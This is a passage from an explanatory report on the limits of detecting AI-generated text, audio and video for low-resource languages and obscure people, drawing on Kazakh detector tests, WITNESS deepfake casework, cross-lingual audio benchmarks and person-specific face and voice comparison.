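| LaBSE | 0.824 | 0.785 | 0.887 | 0.932 |

When the classifiers had to work on languages they had not been trained on, eight of the nine did worse on the low-resource group. Lucas and colleagues report the largest gaps for languages with their own scripts, such as Amharic, which is written in Ethiopic. After training on all the languages together, all nine did better on the low-resource group.

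This is good evidence that detection can work in languages with little text, provided that developers have some labelled examples. It is weaker evidence that honest writers in those languages are safe from false accusations. The human texts came from fact-checkers and the machine texts from news articles, so a classifier could have learned to tell the sources apart. The collection also has original human writing in only 38 of the 58 low-resource languages, and an F1 score doesn't show how many human texts a detector flags.

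Ozaman (2026) measured this for Kazakh in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, using 3,811 passages that were online before ChatGPT's release. The table shows how five public detectors, all trained on English, performed on the test portion at their default cutoffs.

| Detector | Human passages flagged | AI passages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| TMR | 81.4% | 52.2% |
| Desklib | 59.3% | 68.6% |
| Fakespot | 25.5% | 35.2% |
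| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| HC3 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

TMR flagged human text more often than AI text, and HC3 flagged nothing. Desklib's detector, which was accurate and even-handed on American students' essays, did little better than guessing in Kazakh, with an AUROC of 0.537. Changing the cutoffs did not help. When Ozaman set them to flag 1% of a separate set of human passages, none of the five detectors caught more than 1.3% of the AI text.

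Ozaman, a native Kazakh speaker, checked 52 of the human passages and found only 33 free of problems such as broken text or apparent machine translation. TMR still flagged 28 of those 33 as AI-written. Ozaman did not test any commercial detectors, and the major ones do not list Kazakh as a supported language. Turnitin returns no AI report for languages it doesn't support, which is safer than returning an unreliable one.

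A classifier that Ozaman trained on Kazakh almost always ranked AI text as more likely to be AI-written than human text, with an AUROC of 0.998. At its default cutoff, however, it wrongly flagged 7.6% of human passages as AI-written. Resetting the cutoff with 391 other human passages reduced this to 0.8%, and the classifier still detected 98.8% of text from the models in its training set. It detected only 47% of text from KazLLM, a model built in Kazakhstan.

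Predictability tests also tend to fail outside English. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), which presents a rival method, reports that Binoculars and a similar detector largely failed across 18 languages, especially in non-Latin scripts. The underlying models split words in these scripts into many small fragments, which makes the probabilities less stable.

### The same detector on two groups

The consequences of a false positive rate depend on what share of texts are AI-written. Suppose a university uses one detector on two groups, each with 1,000 honest writers. The detector wrongly flags 1% of the honest writers in the first group, who resemble the people whose writing its developers used, and 10% of those in the second. In each group, 5% of all texts are AI-written, or about 53 alongside the 1,000 honest ones, and the detector catches 90% of the AI-written texts.

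| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Honest writers flagged | 10 | 100 |
| AI-written texts flagged | 47 | 47 |
| All texts flagged | 57 | 147 |
| Share of flagged writers who are innocent | 17% | 68% |

In general, if π is the share of texts that are AI-written, f the false positive rate and d the share of AI texts that the detector catches, then

innocent share = f(1 − π) / [f(1 − π) + dπ]

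A teacher who trusted every flag would be wrong about one in six flagged writers in the first group and two in three in the second. If the detector caught only half of the AI texts, the share of flagged writers who are innocent would rise to 28% in the first group and 79% in the second. By Ozaman's figures for Kazakh, 93% of Fakespot's flags would fall on honest writers if 5% of texts were AI-written.

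If the second group made up one in twenty of the university's honest writers, the overall false positive rate would be 1.45%, close to what a vendor might advertise.

### Before using a detector on an untested group

A teacher or editor should first ask the vendor for the false positive rate on human writing of the same language, kind and approximate length. A rate measured on other material is little help. For example, GPTZero advertises a rate of 0.08% across four commercial kinds of text, according to *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), but that doesn't cover a 200-word school essay by someone who has studied English for two years. Teachers and editors should also ask about groups other than language learners. *BAID* (2025) includes tests for African American and Singaporean English, and *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) describes anecdotal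 reports of detectors mistaking autistic people's writing for AI.

A false-positive rate is also less certain when it is measured on fewer texts. If a detector flags none of 100 human-written texts, its true rate could still be about 3%. It takes about 300 such texts with no false flags to be reasonably sure that the rate is below 1%.

If the vendor has no such figure, the teacher can run a small test with essays from before December 2022, or with new ones that students write under supervision. Even 50 essays would be enough to reveal a detector that performs as badly as TMR or Desklib's does in Kazakh, but not enough to show that a detector is safe.

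The vendor should also explain which verdicts count as a flag, since GPTZero and Pangram can both return "mixed". In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers counted mixed and low-confidence verdicts as AI. The school or newsroom has to decide whether it objects to people using AI to translate or correct their own work, because a detector can't settle that.

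A plagiarism checker can show the passage that a student copied, but an AI detector provides no such evidence, so neither the teacher nor the student can check its result. Ozaman advises treating a flag as a reason for a conversation and never as proof. Drafts, notes, the document's editing history and the writer's ability to explain the text are better evidence.

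## Testing whether a recording is AI-generated

Suppose a voice message circulates in which the village councillor seems to admit taking a bribe from the school's builder. An editor can upload it to a general detector, which looks for traces that generating software leaves in anyone's voice and doesn't compare the recording with the councillor's own voice. In principle, then, a recording of a villager is no harder to check than one of a president. The language, the phone and the number of times people have forwarded the file can matter much more than how well known the speaker is.

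### What a detector learns

Like a text classifier, a detector of fake recordings learns whatever separates its genuine examples from its fake ones. In fake speech, this may be odd frequency patterns or an unnatural rhythm. In fake video, it may be strange skin texture, inconsistent lighting or lips that don't match the words. Different generators leave different traces. Roca, Postiglione and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing the MNW Benchmark for AI Forensics*, report that consistently good detection depends partly on training with a wide range of these traces.

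Many audio detectors use a speech model, trained on a large amount of speech, to turn a clip into a list of numbers. A small classifier then uses those numbers to separate genuine clips from fake ones. But the numbers also reflect the language, the speaker and the microphone, so a classifier trained only on English clips can misclassify both genuine and fake Amharic speech.

A detector can also learn to rely on cues unrelated to how a recording looks or sounds, such as its length. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested Skyra, a language model adapted to judge videos from 16 frames and the time of each frame. One version of Skyra flagged 34% of one generator's clips as AI-generated when their lengths varied, and 96% when nearly all lasted about five seconds. Across eight generators, it flagged clips ending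 at exactly five seconds more often than other clips, by 48.6 percentage points. When the researchers replaced the times with frame numbers and left the pictures unchanged, the gap shrank to 1.5 points. Skyra probably learned this shortcut because ending at exactly five seconds was correlated with the label in its training data.

Harmless editing can trigger a false alarm too. In a Georgian court case against protesters, a detector flagged a video because somebody had blurred parts of it and drawn a red circle around a key area. *AUDDT* (2025), a toolkit for comparing audio detectors, gives evidence that some training methods lead detectors to flag genuine speech cleaned by noise-removal software. It also found that a speech detector's average accuracy fell from 71% on speech to 52% on other sounds.

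### Cases sent to WITNESS

WITNESS, a human rights organisation, set up the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force in March 2023. Journalists, fact-checkers and human rights groups send it suspicious recordings, and forensic experts analyse them with some of the most advanced detectors. In 36% of the cases, the detectors gave no result or an unreliable one, according to WITNESS's *Overview of TRIED*. Audio recordings made up 64% of the cases, videos 31% and images 5%. Partners in Africa sent 30% of the cases, those in Asia and Europe 28% each, and those in Latin America 14%.

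*Five Real-World Failures Expose Need for Effective Detection of AI-Generated Media* (anlen, 2025) describes a leaked recording in which a former Cambodian prime minister seemed to order an assassination. Some of the detection tools didn't support Khmer, the country's main language, and background noise and heavy compression made the analysis harder. The paper also describes a walkie-talkie transmission from Sudan in which military leaders seemed to order attacks on civilians. The detectors had not been trained on walkie-talkie audio, which often uses different frequencies from ordinary recordings. The analysts reported low confidence and gave no verdict.

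Some footage contains nothing that a detector can analyse. In June 2025 the Force received a clip of Israeli strikes on Borhan Street in Tehran. Somebody had filmed a monitor playing security-camera footage, which removed the original file's metadata and blurred the fine detail that detectors use. Many detectors also examine only faces, so they are ineffective on explosions, fires and night-time operations (Wojciak and anlen, 2025, *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection*).

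WITNESS's *Expression of interest*, a form for people who want to join the Force, describes the Force as handling some of the most difficult cases, so the 36% is not an estimate for everyday recordings. WITNESS's *New Global Benchmark Sets Standard for Truly Effective AI Detection* puts the number of cases at over 40, so each one accounts for about two percentage points. However, a local journalist with a free online detector would probably get fewer reliable answers from the same files than the Force's experts did.

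### Separating language from sound quality

An unfamiliar language and poor recording quality often occur together, as they did in the Cambodian case, so casework can't show how much each one impairs detection. An experiment can, if it changes the language and keeps everything else as similar as possible.

Li, Alber and colleagues (2025) came close to this in *HQ-MPSD*. They took audiobook recordings in eight languages, cloned the readers' voices with a single program, and replaced a few genuine words in each clip with cloned ones. They applied smoothing and background effects by the same procedure in every language, then trained five detectors only on English.

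The table shows three of the detectors. The equal error rate is a detector's error rate at the cutoff where the share of genuine recordings it flags equals the share of fakes it misses, and guessing gives a rate of 50%.

| Detector | English | Best unseen language | Worst unseen language |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDAM, designed for partly fake speech | 0.3% | 27.5% (Italian) | 36.1% (Polish) |
| Classifier using a multilingual speech model | 0.6% | 41.0% (Portuguese) | 44.3% (Italian) |
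| Classifier using a traditional summary of sound frequencies | 4.3% | 21.6% (Polish) | 31.4% (Spanish) |

The two detectors that were almost perfect in English failed badly in other languages. The traditional method was the least accurate of the five in English but the most accurate in most of the other languages. Polish was TDAM's worst language and the traditional method's best, so it isn't simply a hard language for detectors. None of the seven unseen languages is short of recorded speech. The detectors failed because of the data their developers trained them on, and the same problem would arise with an Amharic recording even if Amharic speech were plentiful.

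Readers and microphones still differed between the languages, so the experiment doesn't isolate language perfectly. Partly fake speech is also harder to detect than a wholly artificial voice. *Language Orthogonalization for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Audio Deepfake Detection* (Kim, Um and Kim, 2026) reports lower error rates in a test of wholly fake and genuine speech in Hindi, Tamil, Thai, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Malay. When the researchers left one language out of training, the average equal error rate in that language was 4.1%. The rate rose to 14.7% when they left out five, although having less training material may explain part of the increase.

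Detectors also make fewer errors when the test language is closely related to the training language. A detector using the speech model XLS-R and trained in a single language had an error rate of 3.3% in a language from the same region, but 11.7% when it had to cross between South and Southeast Asia. Training on one language from each region gave an error rate of 3.0% on the remaining four languages, compared with 10.8% when both training languages came from the same region. A developer who can collect examples in only two languages should therefore choose them from different regions.

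Kim and colleagues also tried to remove the language from the numbers before classification:

x′ = x − gW

Here x is the speech model's list of numbers for a clip, g is a description of the clip's language from a separate language-recognition model, and W is a matrix, fitted on genuine speech, that predicts x from g. Subtracting that prediction from x leaves what can't be predicted from the language, which should include the traces of a generator. The method requires no recordings in the new language. On average it cut the error rate by 9% to 17%, for example from 14.7% to 12.4% with five languages left out.

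### Detectors that work across languages

Wojciak and anlen report that audio detection seems to be moving towards models that perform equally well in every language. But in the Force's 2025 cases, experts still named Khmer, Libyan Arabic and Bolivian Spanish as missing from training data. A detector trained on a major language such as Spanish may therefore not have been trained on all its varieties.

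*Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (2026) trained detectors on Chinese and English and tested them on Spanish, French, Japanese, Italian and Korean. Its method, built on the multilingual speech recogniser Whisper, improved detection in all five. *Generalizable Detection of Audio Deepfakes* (2025) ran a detector on genuine speech from people of different ages, ethnicities, locations and first languages, and found no sign of bias against any group. The few false alarms were on files with much poorer sound. This result concerns speakers' backgrounds, so the detector might still fail on a language missing from its training data.

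*BabelFake* (2026), which tested detectors on fake video with sound, found that no language was consistently the hardest. The ranking of languages by difficulty depended on the detector and its training data. This is consistent with *AT-ADD*, which found a weak link between the number of training clips in a language and detectors' performance in it. A detector trained on one language can fail in another, but once training covers many languages, the amount of material in each is a poor predictor of performance.

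Poor recordings remain a problem even with better language coverage. *ML-ITW* (2026) collected genuine and fake speech of 180 public figures, in 14 languages, from seven social media platforms. Detectors that did well on standard tests often lost their advantage on these clips. Better training data helped a lot but didn't close the gap.

### Unfamiliar faces and scenes

In video, faces, lighting and backgrounds may also differ from the training data. The Force's experts warned that compression and darker skin together could make detectors inaccurate on a video of a former president of Ghana. According to research cited in *TRIED* (anlen and Wojciak, 2025), popular training sets consist largely of white faces, and videos of other people are more likely to be labelled fake.

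The Deepfake-Eval-2024 collection covered 49 languages, but 80% of its videos were in English. *MAVOS-DD* (Croitoru, Hondru and colleagues, 2025) later tested detectors on nearly 350 hours of video in eight languages, training them on six and keeping German and Hindi for testing. The best detector, AVFF, had an AUROC of 0.97 on languages and generators it had been trained on, and 0.93 when the test also included the two new languages.

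The results by language were less consistent. AVFF scored 0.93 in German, which was not in its training data, and 0.94 in English, which was. In Hindi it scored only 0.78. Language may not fully explain the differences, because the genuine clips came from different YouTube channels in each country. TALL, a detector that examines only the pictures, also dropped from 0.85 to 0.78 when the test included the new languages. Part of that drop probably comes from clips with genuine pictures and fake sound, which TALL can't detect.

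Unfamiliar generators lowered the performance of two of the detectors more than unfamiliar languages did. TALL's AUROC fell to 0.73 with unfamiliar generators. MRDF's fell from 0.92 to 0.81 with unfamiliar generators but only to 0.89 with unfamiliar languages.

RA-Bench, by Liang, Ma and colleagues, is the largest of these tests on footage without a speaking face. It contains 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters, accidents and other public events. The researchers gave the first frame and a description of each clip to nine video generators, which produced 16,056 fakes. This imitates someone turning a real photograph into a false video. All the clips are silent, so language played no part in the results.

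Seven of the 19 detectors were conventional, with AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.99 on earlier public tests. On RA-Bench, their average AUROC ranged from 0.44 to 0.57 across generators. With cutoffs that flagged 5% of the real clips, they flagged an average of only 4.4% of the fakes from the five commercial generators.

General-purpose models did only somewhat better. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the ten tested, averaged about 63% across real and fake clips. GPT-5.5 called almost everything real, so it recognised more than 99% of the real clips but at most 4.4% of the fakes. Both models have successors, so these scores may understate what current models can do.

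RA-Bench also isolates the effect of sharing a video online. The researchers took 150 of the real clips and their fake counterparts and processed both in the same way. In five set-ups using models trained specifically to detect AI video, the average share of fakes detected fell as follows:

| Processing | Fakes detected |
|---|---|
| None | 46.0% |
| Conversion to another video format and back | 29.9% |
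| Conversion and a news logo | 14.0% |
| Conversion and half the resolution | 7.9% |
| Conversion, half the resolution, fewer frames per second and a news logo | 1.4% |

When a logo was added, the models increasingly labelled all the clips real, including the fakes. The opposite happened in the Georgian case, where an edit made a genuine video look fake. Processing affects recordings of famous and obscure events alike, but for an obscure event, a much-forwarded copy may be the only one a checker can find.

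### Choosing a detector

Roca and colleagues built the Microsoft-Northwestern-WITNESS (MNW) benchmark to test detectors on output from many generators. It has over 50,000 items, and Microsoft's project page lists its latest update as spring 2026. The first version included 40,000 audio clips. Forty voice generators each produced 250 clips, and the team made three altered copies of every clip by adding static, adding background noise or changing the speed. The other items are mainly images, plus ten clips from each of 27 video generators.

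MNW has two important gaps for a newsroom that works in Amharic. The scripts for its audio clips come from an English collection, so a good score doesn't show that a detector works in other languages. Its generated items are also all fake, so a detector that flagged every file would get a perfect score on them, and a tester has to add genuine recordings. The benchmark does include real cases from WITNESS, which experts labelled as likely manipulated, likely authentic or, when they couldn't reach a conclusion, inconsistent.

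TRIED, short for Truly Innovative and Effective AI Detection, is WITNESS's checklist for judging detectors by more than accuracy. It is based on the Force's cases from March 2023 to April 2025 and on interviews with its experts and the fact-checkers they helped, as anlen and Wojciak explain in the 2026 conference version. A newsroom can turn its six criteria into questions for a supplier:

| Criterion | Question |
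|---|---|
| Real-world performance | Does the detector work on compressed files, background noise and overlapping voices? |
| Transparency | Does it explain its result and disclose gaps in its training data? |
| Accessibility | Can our staff afford it, and can they use it without programming skills? |
| Fairness | Have outside testers tried it on people, languages and places like ours? |
| Durability | When did you last update it, and will you withdraw it when updates stop? |
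| Use with other checks | Does it present its result as one piece of evidence or as a final answer? |

The checklist produces no score, and a supplier's answers may be too favourable. The newsroom can check the most important answer itself by sending some genuine Amharic voice messages through the same messaging app as the suspicious one, then running them through the detector. If the detector flags several of them, the editor should disregard its result for the councillor. If it flags none of ten, it may still have a high false positive rate, as with small tests of text detectors.

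### Watermarks and provenance records

A watermark is a signal that a generator hides in its output and that matching software can detect. A provenance record is attached to a file and describes the device or program that made it and any edits since. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for such records, which uses digital signatures to reveal tampering. Neither method depends on who appears in a recording or what language they speak. If a generator watermarked the councillor's fake confession, software could detect the mark as easily as in a fake of the French president.

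Watermarks and signed provenance records both depend on the equipment used and on what has happened to the file. A forger can choose a generator that adds no watermark. A villager's old phone probably creates no signed record, and any record it does create may be lost, since social media and messaging apps often rewrite a file's metadata. Playing the file aloud and recording it on another phone removes the record completely. According to anlen and Wojciak, unequal access to technology is one reason why provenance standards can't work everywhere. In December 2025, these standards were still far from widely or consistently adopted.

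A recording without a watermark may still be AI-generated. A missing provenance record doesn't show that a recording is fake, and newsrooms that treated unsigned recordings as suspicious would most often doubt people with cheap phones. A valid record is useful, but it doesn't prove that the events shown are real. Somebody could point a signing camera at a screen playing a fake, and the camera would correctly record when it made the new video.

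### After an inconclusive result

An inconclusive result is no evidence either way, and a "genuine" result from a weak detector is hardly any evidence that a clip is real. Suppose an editor thinks a clip is 50% likely to be fake and uses a detector as poor as the conventional ones were on RA-Bench's commercial fakes. If the detector doesn't flag the clip, the clip is still 50% likely to be fake.

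In a case about Evo Morales, the former president of Bolivia, the Force received a recording of the leaked audio playing on another device. The editor should start by looking for an earlier copy of the councillor's message. The person who first received it may still have the original file, with less compression and more metadata. If the detector works on that file, the editor can ignore the result from the forwarded copy.

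People can often find evidence that a detector can't. The Force's experts used other methods in 33% of cases, including checking metadata, analysing the content themselves and tracking the accounts that shared it. A native Spanish-speaking linguist studied the speech rhythms and grammar in one alleged recording of Morales and helped confirm that it was authentic. For the councillor's message, someone from the area might notice the wrong dialect, or know that the builder was abroad on the day of the supposed conversation.

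If experts can't determine whether AI produced the recording, the newsroom should report that and explain why. Fact-checkers often find confidence scores hard to interpret, so publishing "62% AI" would probably mislead readers. If the accusation rests only on this recording, the newsroom has no good evidence for it.

Sometimes the person in a genuine recording claims that it is fake. A vice-presidential candidate in Ghana dismissed a video of his own speech as a deepfake, although it showed a large crowd and a sign-language interpreter, and several cameras had filmed the event. The Force's experts confirmed that it was authentic, but they found this harder than proving manipulation because no single trace shows that a recording is real. Free detectors can make such denials more convincing by wrongly flagging real footage, as some did with a video of Phyo Min Thein, a former chief minister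 of Yangon in Myanmar. People make the same mistake. In RA-Bench's human test, 22.8% of judgments on real clips wrongly labelled them AI-generated.

If the councillor denied making a filmed promise about the school, the editor would need evidence that the meeting took place and that the councillor spoke those words. Even if only one phone was filming, the people in the room can describe what they heard, and another villager may have photographs. The editor can also ask the councillor which words are false and what was said instead. A detector result is a minor part of this evidence, even if it finds no trace of AI, because a general detector would not flag an actor who imitated the councillor's voice without software.

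## Testing whether a recording shows the real person

Comparing a suspicious recording with genuine recordings of the councillor might expose an actor whom a general detector would miss. This kind of test checks whether two recordings show the same person, so it doesn't depend on which generator, if any, a forger used. But it needs genuine recordings of that person.

Researchers call this person-of-interest detection and usually develop it for politicians and celebrities. Affatato, Mandelli and colleagues (2026), in *MOTIF*, assume that a public figure "is abundantly recorded". The councillor is not, so the method can help only if it works with a few clips or the councillor can record new ones.

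### How the comparison works

Developers train a model on genuine videos of several thousand people, often from VoxCeleb2, a collection of interview footage. The model learns to turn a face into a list of numbers, so that two videos of the same person produce similar lists. The councillor doesn't have to be among those people. A checker then runs the model on the suspect video and on genuine videos of the councillor, known as reference videos, and compares the lists.

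*CUPID* (Affatato, Mandelli and colleagues, 2026), which the same team published in June, fits a three-dimensional model to the face in each frame and flattens the skin into a map. The nose is always in the same place on the map, whichever way the person was facing. CUPID turns each map into 192 numbers and scores the suspect video with

S = max (rᵢ · tⱼ)

where rᵢ is the list for reference frame i and tⱼ is the list for suspect frame j. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. CUPID scales every list so that two identical ones score 1. It calls the video real if S reaches a threshold, and fake otherwise. With ten frames from each of ten reference videos and ten from the suspect video, it makes 1,000 comparisons and keeps only the highest, because a genuine video should contain at least a few moments that closely resemble earlier footage.

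Suppose each list had only two numbers. The councillor's two reference videos give (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), a genuine new video gives (0.6, 0.8), and a fake gives (0, 1).

| Suspect video | Similarity to first reference | Similarity to second reference | Score | Verdict at a threshold of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 0.60 | 0.96 | 0.96 | Real |
| Fake | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.60 | Fake |

If the checker had only the first reference video, the genuine video would score 0.60 and the detector would call it fake.

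The checker also has to choose the threshold, usually without any known fakes of the person. Cozzolino, Pianese and colleagues (2022), in *Audio-Visual Person-of-Interest DeepFake Detection*, do this by comparing the reference videos with one another. They convert each score into

z = (S − μ) / σ

where μ and σ are the average and standard deviation of the scores that the person's genuine videos receive against each other. If those scores follow a bell curve, 10% of genuine recordings fall below z = −1.28. With μ at 0.90 and σ at 0.05, for example, a false positive rate of 10% requires a threshold of about 0.84. A checker who has only one reference video has nothing to compare it with, and so can't calculate μ or σ at all.

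### From hours of footage to a few minutes

*Protecting World Leaders Against Deep Fakes* (2019) introduced the first well-known detector of this kind, which needed hours of video of each politician and a new model for each new person. The detector divided the footage into ten-second clips and tracked 18 facial movements and two head rotations in each. It then calculated how strongly each pair of these 20 features moved together, which gave 190 numbers describing the person's mannerisms.

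A year later, Agarwal, El-Gaaly and colleagues replaced the individual models with a general one in *Detecting Deep-Fake Videos from Appearance and Behavior* (2020). Their system finds the known person whose face best matches the clip and, separately, the known person whose movements match best. In a face swap these should be two different people, because the forger has put one person's face on another person's performance.

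The researchers also varied how much reference footage they used for a group of American political figures.

| Four-second reference clips | Combined length | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 seconds | 65.4% |
| 30 | 2 minutes | 92.2% |
| 100 | 7 minutes | 94.0% |
| 1,000 | 67 minutes | 97.3% |
| 2,000 | 133 minutes | 97.7% |

Two minutes of footage gave most of the benefit of two hours. This is encouraging for the councillor, but the researchers picked the clips at random from hours of video, so the two minutes probably covered many occasions. Two minutes cut from one wedding video would be much less varied. Agarwal and colleagues add that the result holds only when the setting is similar, because a person moves differently in a casual conversation than in a formal speech.

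In later work, variety again mattered more than length. Cozzolino and colleagues ask for at least ten reference videos of about 30 seconds each. Their detector's AUROC reached 0.92 with several reference videos but never rose above 0.84 with only one, however long it was. In tests of CUPID, going from one reference video to ten raised the AUROC by 11 points on one collection and 7 on another, while taking more frames from the same videos made almost no difference. Ten short clips from ten different days are therefore a much better reference set than an hour of footage from one ceremony.

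Genuine photos can also serve as references when the suspect item is a picture. *Guard Me If You Know Me* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used 20 to 30 per person and reached AUROCs of 0.89 to nearly 1.00 against 14 generators. With one photo per person, a reduced version of the method scored 0.71 to 0.90 on other collections. The different collections and reduced method may explain part of that drop.

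### Faces missing from the training videos

Even with plenty of reference videos, a detector can work badly for people who differ from those in its training data. The table shows AUROCs for Affatato and colleagues' two detectors on videos at their original quality.

| Test collection | CUPID | MOTIF |
|---|---|---|
| DF-TIMIT (older face swaps) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| FakeAVCeleb (celebrities) | 0.90 | 0.79 |
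| DeepSpeak (many recent generators) | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| KoDF (Korean subjects) | 0.79 | 0.95 |

CUPID did worst on the Korean collection. Affatato and colleagues suspect this is because VoxCeleb2 contains few Koreans. The fakes don't seem unusually hard to detect, since four general detectors scored 0.88 to 0.92 on the same collection.

A shortage of Korean training videos can't be the full explanation, because MOTIF also learned from VoxCeleb2 yet scored 0.95 on the Korean videos, higher than on DeepSpeak. MOTIF's test included lip-sync fakes, which the researchers left out of CUPID's, but MOTIF also scored well on the other Korean fakes alone, with 0.97 on face swaps and 0.90 on videos that borrow another person's movements. MOTIF describes the shape and movement of the face and ignores skin, while CUPID relies on the skin's appearance, which may carry over less well to unfamiliar groups.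 Neither paper tests that idea or gives separate results for African faces.

These AUROCs also reflect easier conditions than an editor would face, since they come from ranking each person's real videos against known fakes of the same person. When Affatato and colleagues used one threshold for everyone in a collection, CUPID judged an average of 83% of videos correctly, giving real and fake videos equal weight, and 75% in the Korean collection. They chose the threshold that worked best on the test videos, so CUPID would probably be somewhat less accurate for an editor with no known fakes of the councillor.

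### Compression and changed words

Person-specific detectors still work well on compressed video, which matters for clips that people have forwarded many times. Heavy compression lowered CUPID's average AUROC only from 0.89 to 0.86, but it lowered the average for the four general detectors from 0.90 to 0.66. General detectors rely on small traces that compression destroys, while person-specific detectors can use features that survive it, such as the shape of a nose. On the original files, however, the best general detector outperformed both CUPID and MOTIF, so it makes sense to run both kinds of test when a good copy exists.

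Lip-sync fakes are much harder for a person-specific detector. A forger takes a genuine video, such as one of the councillor speaking at a meeting, and changes only the sound and the mouth. The face is still the councillor's, so a comparison of faces will correctly find a match. To address this, MOTIF also tracks 968 points on the lips, but it scored only 0.64 on FakeAVCeleb's lip-sync fakes. LipForensics, a general detector that examines mouth movements, scored 0.96 on the same fakes. Heavy compression lowered both scores to about 0.60, which is close to guessing.

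For this kind of fake, a checker may do better to look for the original video. If someone who was at the meeting still has it, the checker can play the two side by side to see where the words differ.

### Comparing voices

The message in which the councillor seems to admit taking a bribe is audio only, so there is only the voice to compare. Most of the cases sent to WITNESS were also audio.

The system by Cozzolino and colleagues compares voices in the same way as faces. It divides speech into three-second segments, turns each into a list of 256 numbers and looks for the closest match in the reference recordings. With voice alone, the system's AUROC was between 0.93 and 0.99 for fakes in which the voice was not the person's own. When a forger had changed only the picture, the AUROC was about 0.50, as expected, because the voice was real.

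The fakes most like the councillor's message used a cloned voice over a genuine picture. The voice comparison caught about 90% of them at a threshold meant to flag 10% of genuine recordings. It would probably catch fewer today, because one of the two test collections used a voice-cloning tool from 2018, and newer tools imitate a speaker more closely.

Background noise also reduces accuracy. When the researchers added strong noise to the sound of Korean videos, the combined face and voice score fell from 0.90 to 0.75. Accuracy could fall by a similar amount for a voice message recorded beside a busy road, where there is no face to check as well.

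A close match does not prove identity either. In another experiment, the system picked the right speaker by voice alone 81% of the time from a group of ten and 50% of the time from a group of 200. Both results are far better than chance, but a councillor's brother might well sound more like the councillor than a stranger would.

The reference recordings must be authentic speech. For a villager, old voice messages to relatives are a good source, particularly if they were sent through the same app as the recording in question, which gives them similar sound quality. The system by Cozzolino and colleagues was trained on interviews, so a checker should confirm that it works on Amharic voice messages before relying on its result.

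### A selfie in place of fame

People who lack public footage, such as a celebrity's interviews, can record reference material on purpose. YouTube has tried this on a large scale with likeness detection, which searches new uploads for the faces of enrolled people. To enrol, a person submits a government-issued ID and a short selfie video, which YouTube turns into a numerical template and compares with the faces in each upload.

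Access nevertheless began with the famous. Rijo (2026), in *Likeness detection*, gives most of the dates below.

| Date | Who could enrol |
|---|---|
| Early 2025 | A few leading creators, such as MrBeast |
| October 2025 | Members of the Partner Program, which shares revenue with established channels |
| March 2026 | A pilot group of officials, political candidates and journalists |
| April 2026 | Entertainers and their agencies |
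| May 2026 | All creators aged 18 or over, where the feature is available |
| December 2026 | Anyone with a YouTube account |

YouTube did not disclose who was in the March pilot, even when Axios asked specifically about President Trump (*YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists*, 2026). In April, celebrities became eligible whether or not they had a channel (YouTube, *Expanding likeness detection to the entertainment industry*, 2026). Android Authority reports that when access widened in May, a spokesperson said beginners would get the same level of protection as people who had been uploading for a decade. The latest step lets people enrol through the mobile app (Bell, *Anyone with a YouTube account can now enroll in its deepfake detection*, 2026). This matters for someone like the councillor, who may own a phone but no computer and has probably never run a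 channel.

People with equal access to the system may not get equally accurate results. According to YouTube's help page, the system also builds templates from the videos a person has uploaded, so someone with hundreds of uploads supplies many more views of their face than someone with one selfie. The research on reference videos suggests that this would help the prolific uploader, but the help page gives no error rates, so nobody outside the company can tell how large the difference is.

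YouTube's tool also has an easier task than CUPID. It only has to find videos that seem to contain an enrolled person's face, and the results can include genuine footage. That person then reviews the videos and decides which to report. This works well because people usually know whether they said something, but it doesn't give anyone else independent evidence that a video is fake.

Axios reports that by March 2026, creators had asked YouTube to remove relatively few of the videos its detection tool found. That could mean harmful fakes of them were rare. The low number of requests is weak evidence about the tool's accuracy, because creators can't use the tool to report videos it missed.

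### What enrolment leaves open

The councillor would have to enrol before a fake appears, because YouTube scans each video only once, when somebody uploads it. A well-known creator expects impersonators and may have a manager who deals with them. A councillor may first hear of likeness detection after a fake has spread around the village, and enrolling then would catch new copies but not the original.

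Some people also cannot enrol. As of November 2026, the feature was still experimental and unavailable in some countries. Enrolment requires an official ID and consent to biometric processing, and YouTube keeps the template for up to three years after the person last signed in. Someone who fears their own government may reasonably refuse. The feature covers only YouTube, so it would not find a fake circulating in a messaging app.

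The tool's coverage of voices is recent and incomplete. In spring 2026 it searched only for faces. *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* (Macdonald, 2026) describes voice as an extra layer that makes matches more accurate. In October, *Made on YouTube 2026* (Stout) reported that detection of speaking voices was due later in the year. On 4 December, YouTube announced that it now detects AI imitations of artists' singing voices (Diab, 2026, *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*). None of these announcements promises that the tool would find a cloned speaking voice played over a photograph of a school.

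YouTube noted in its March announcement, *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists*, that it may keep parody and satire online even when the system finds a match. Since August 2026, a claim can block a video completely, but the uploader can dispute it, for example by arguing that the footage is unaltered. This safeguard matters when the person in the video holds power. A councillor recorded making a real promise could claim that the recording was fake, and a villager who uploaded it might not know how to object.

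None of this much helps an editor who receives a suspicious clip. YouTube's tool can't identify people who haven't enrolled, and it shows matches only to the enrolled person and those who help run their channel. The editor would have to collect reference recordings and run a separate detector. Cozzolino and colleagues have published their code, but using it takes programming skill.

The collection should include around ten genuine clips from different days, preferably held by several people and recorded before the dispute began. If the councillor supplies all of them, the editor should consider that someone who wants to disown a real recording might choose unrepresentative ones. The editor should also hold back a few genuine clips and test the detector on them, along with clips of a relative who resembles the councillor. If the detector rejects the genuine clips or accepts the relative's,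 the editor can't rely on its result for the suspicious recording.

If the wedding video is all that exists, the councillor can record new clips in different places and light. The new clips are good references for a face, which changes slowly, but weaker ones for a voice, which the councillor could disguise.

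## Choosing test subjects and establishing the right answers

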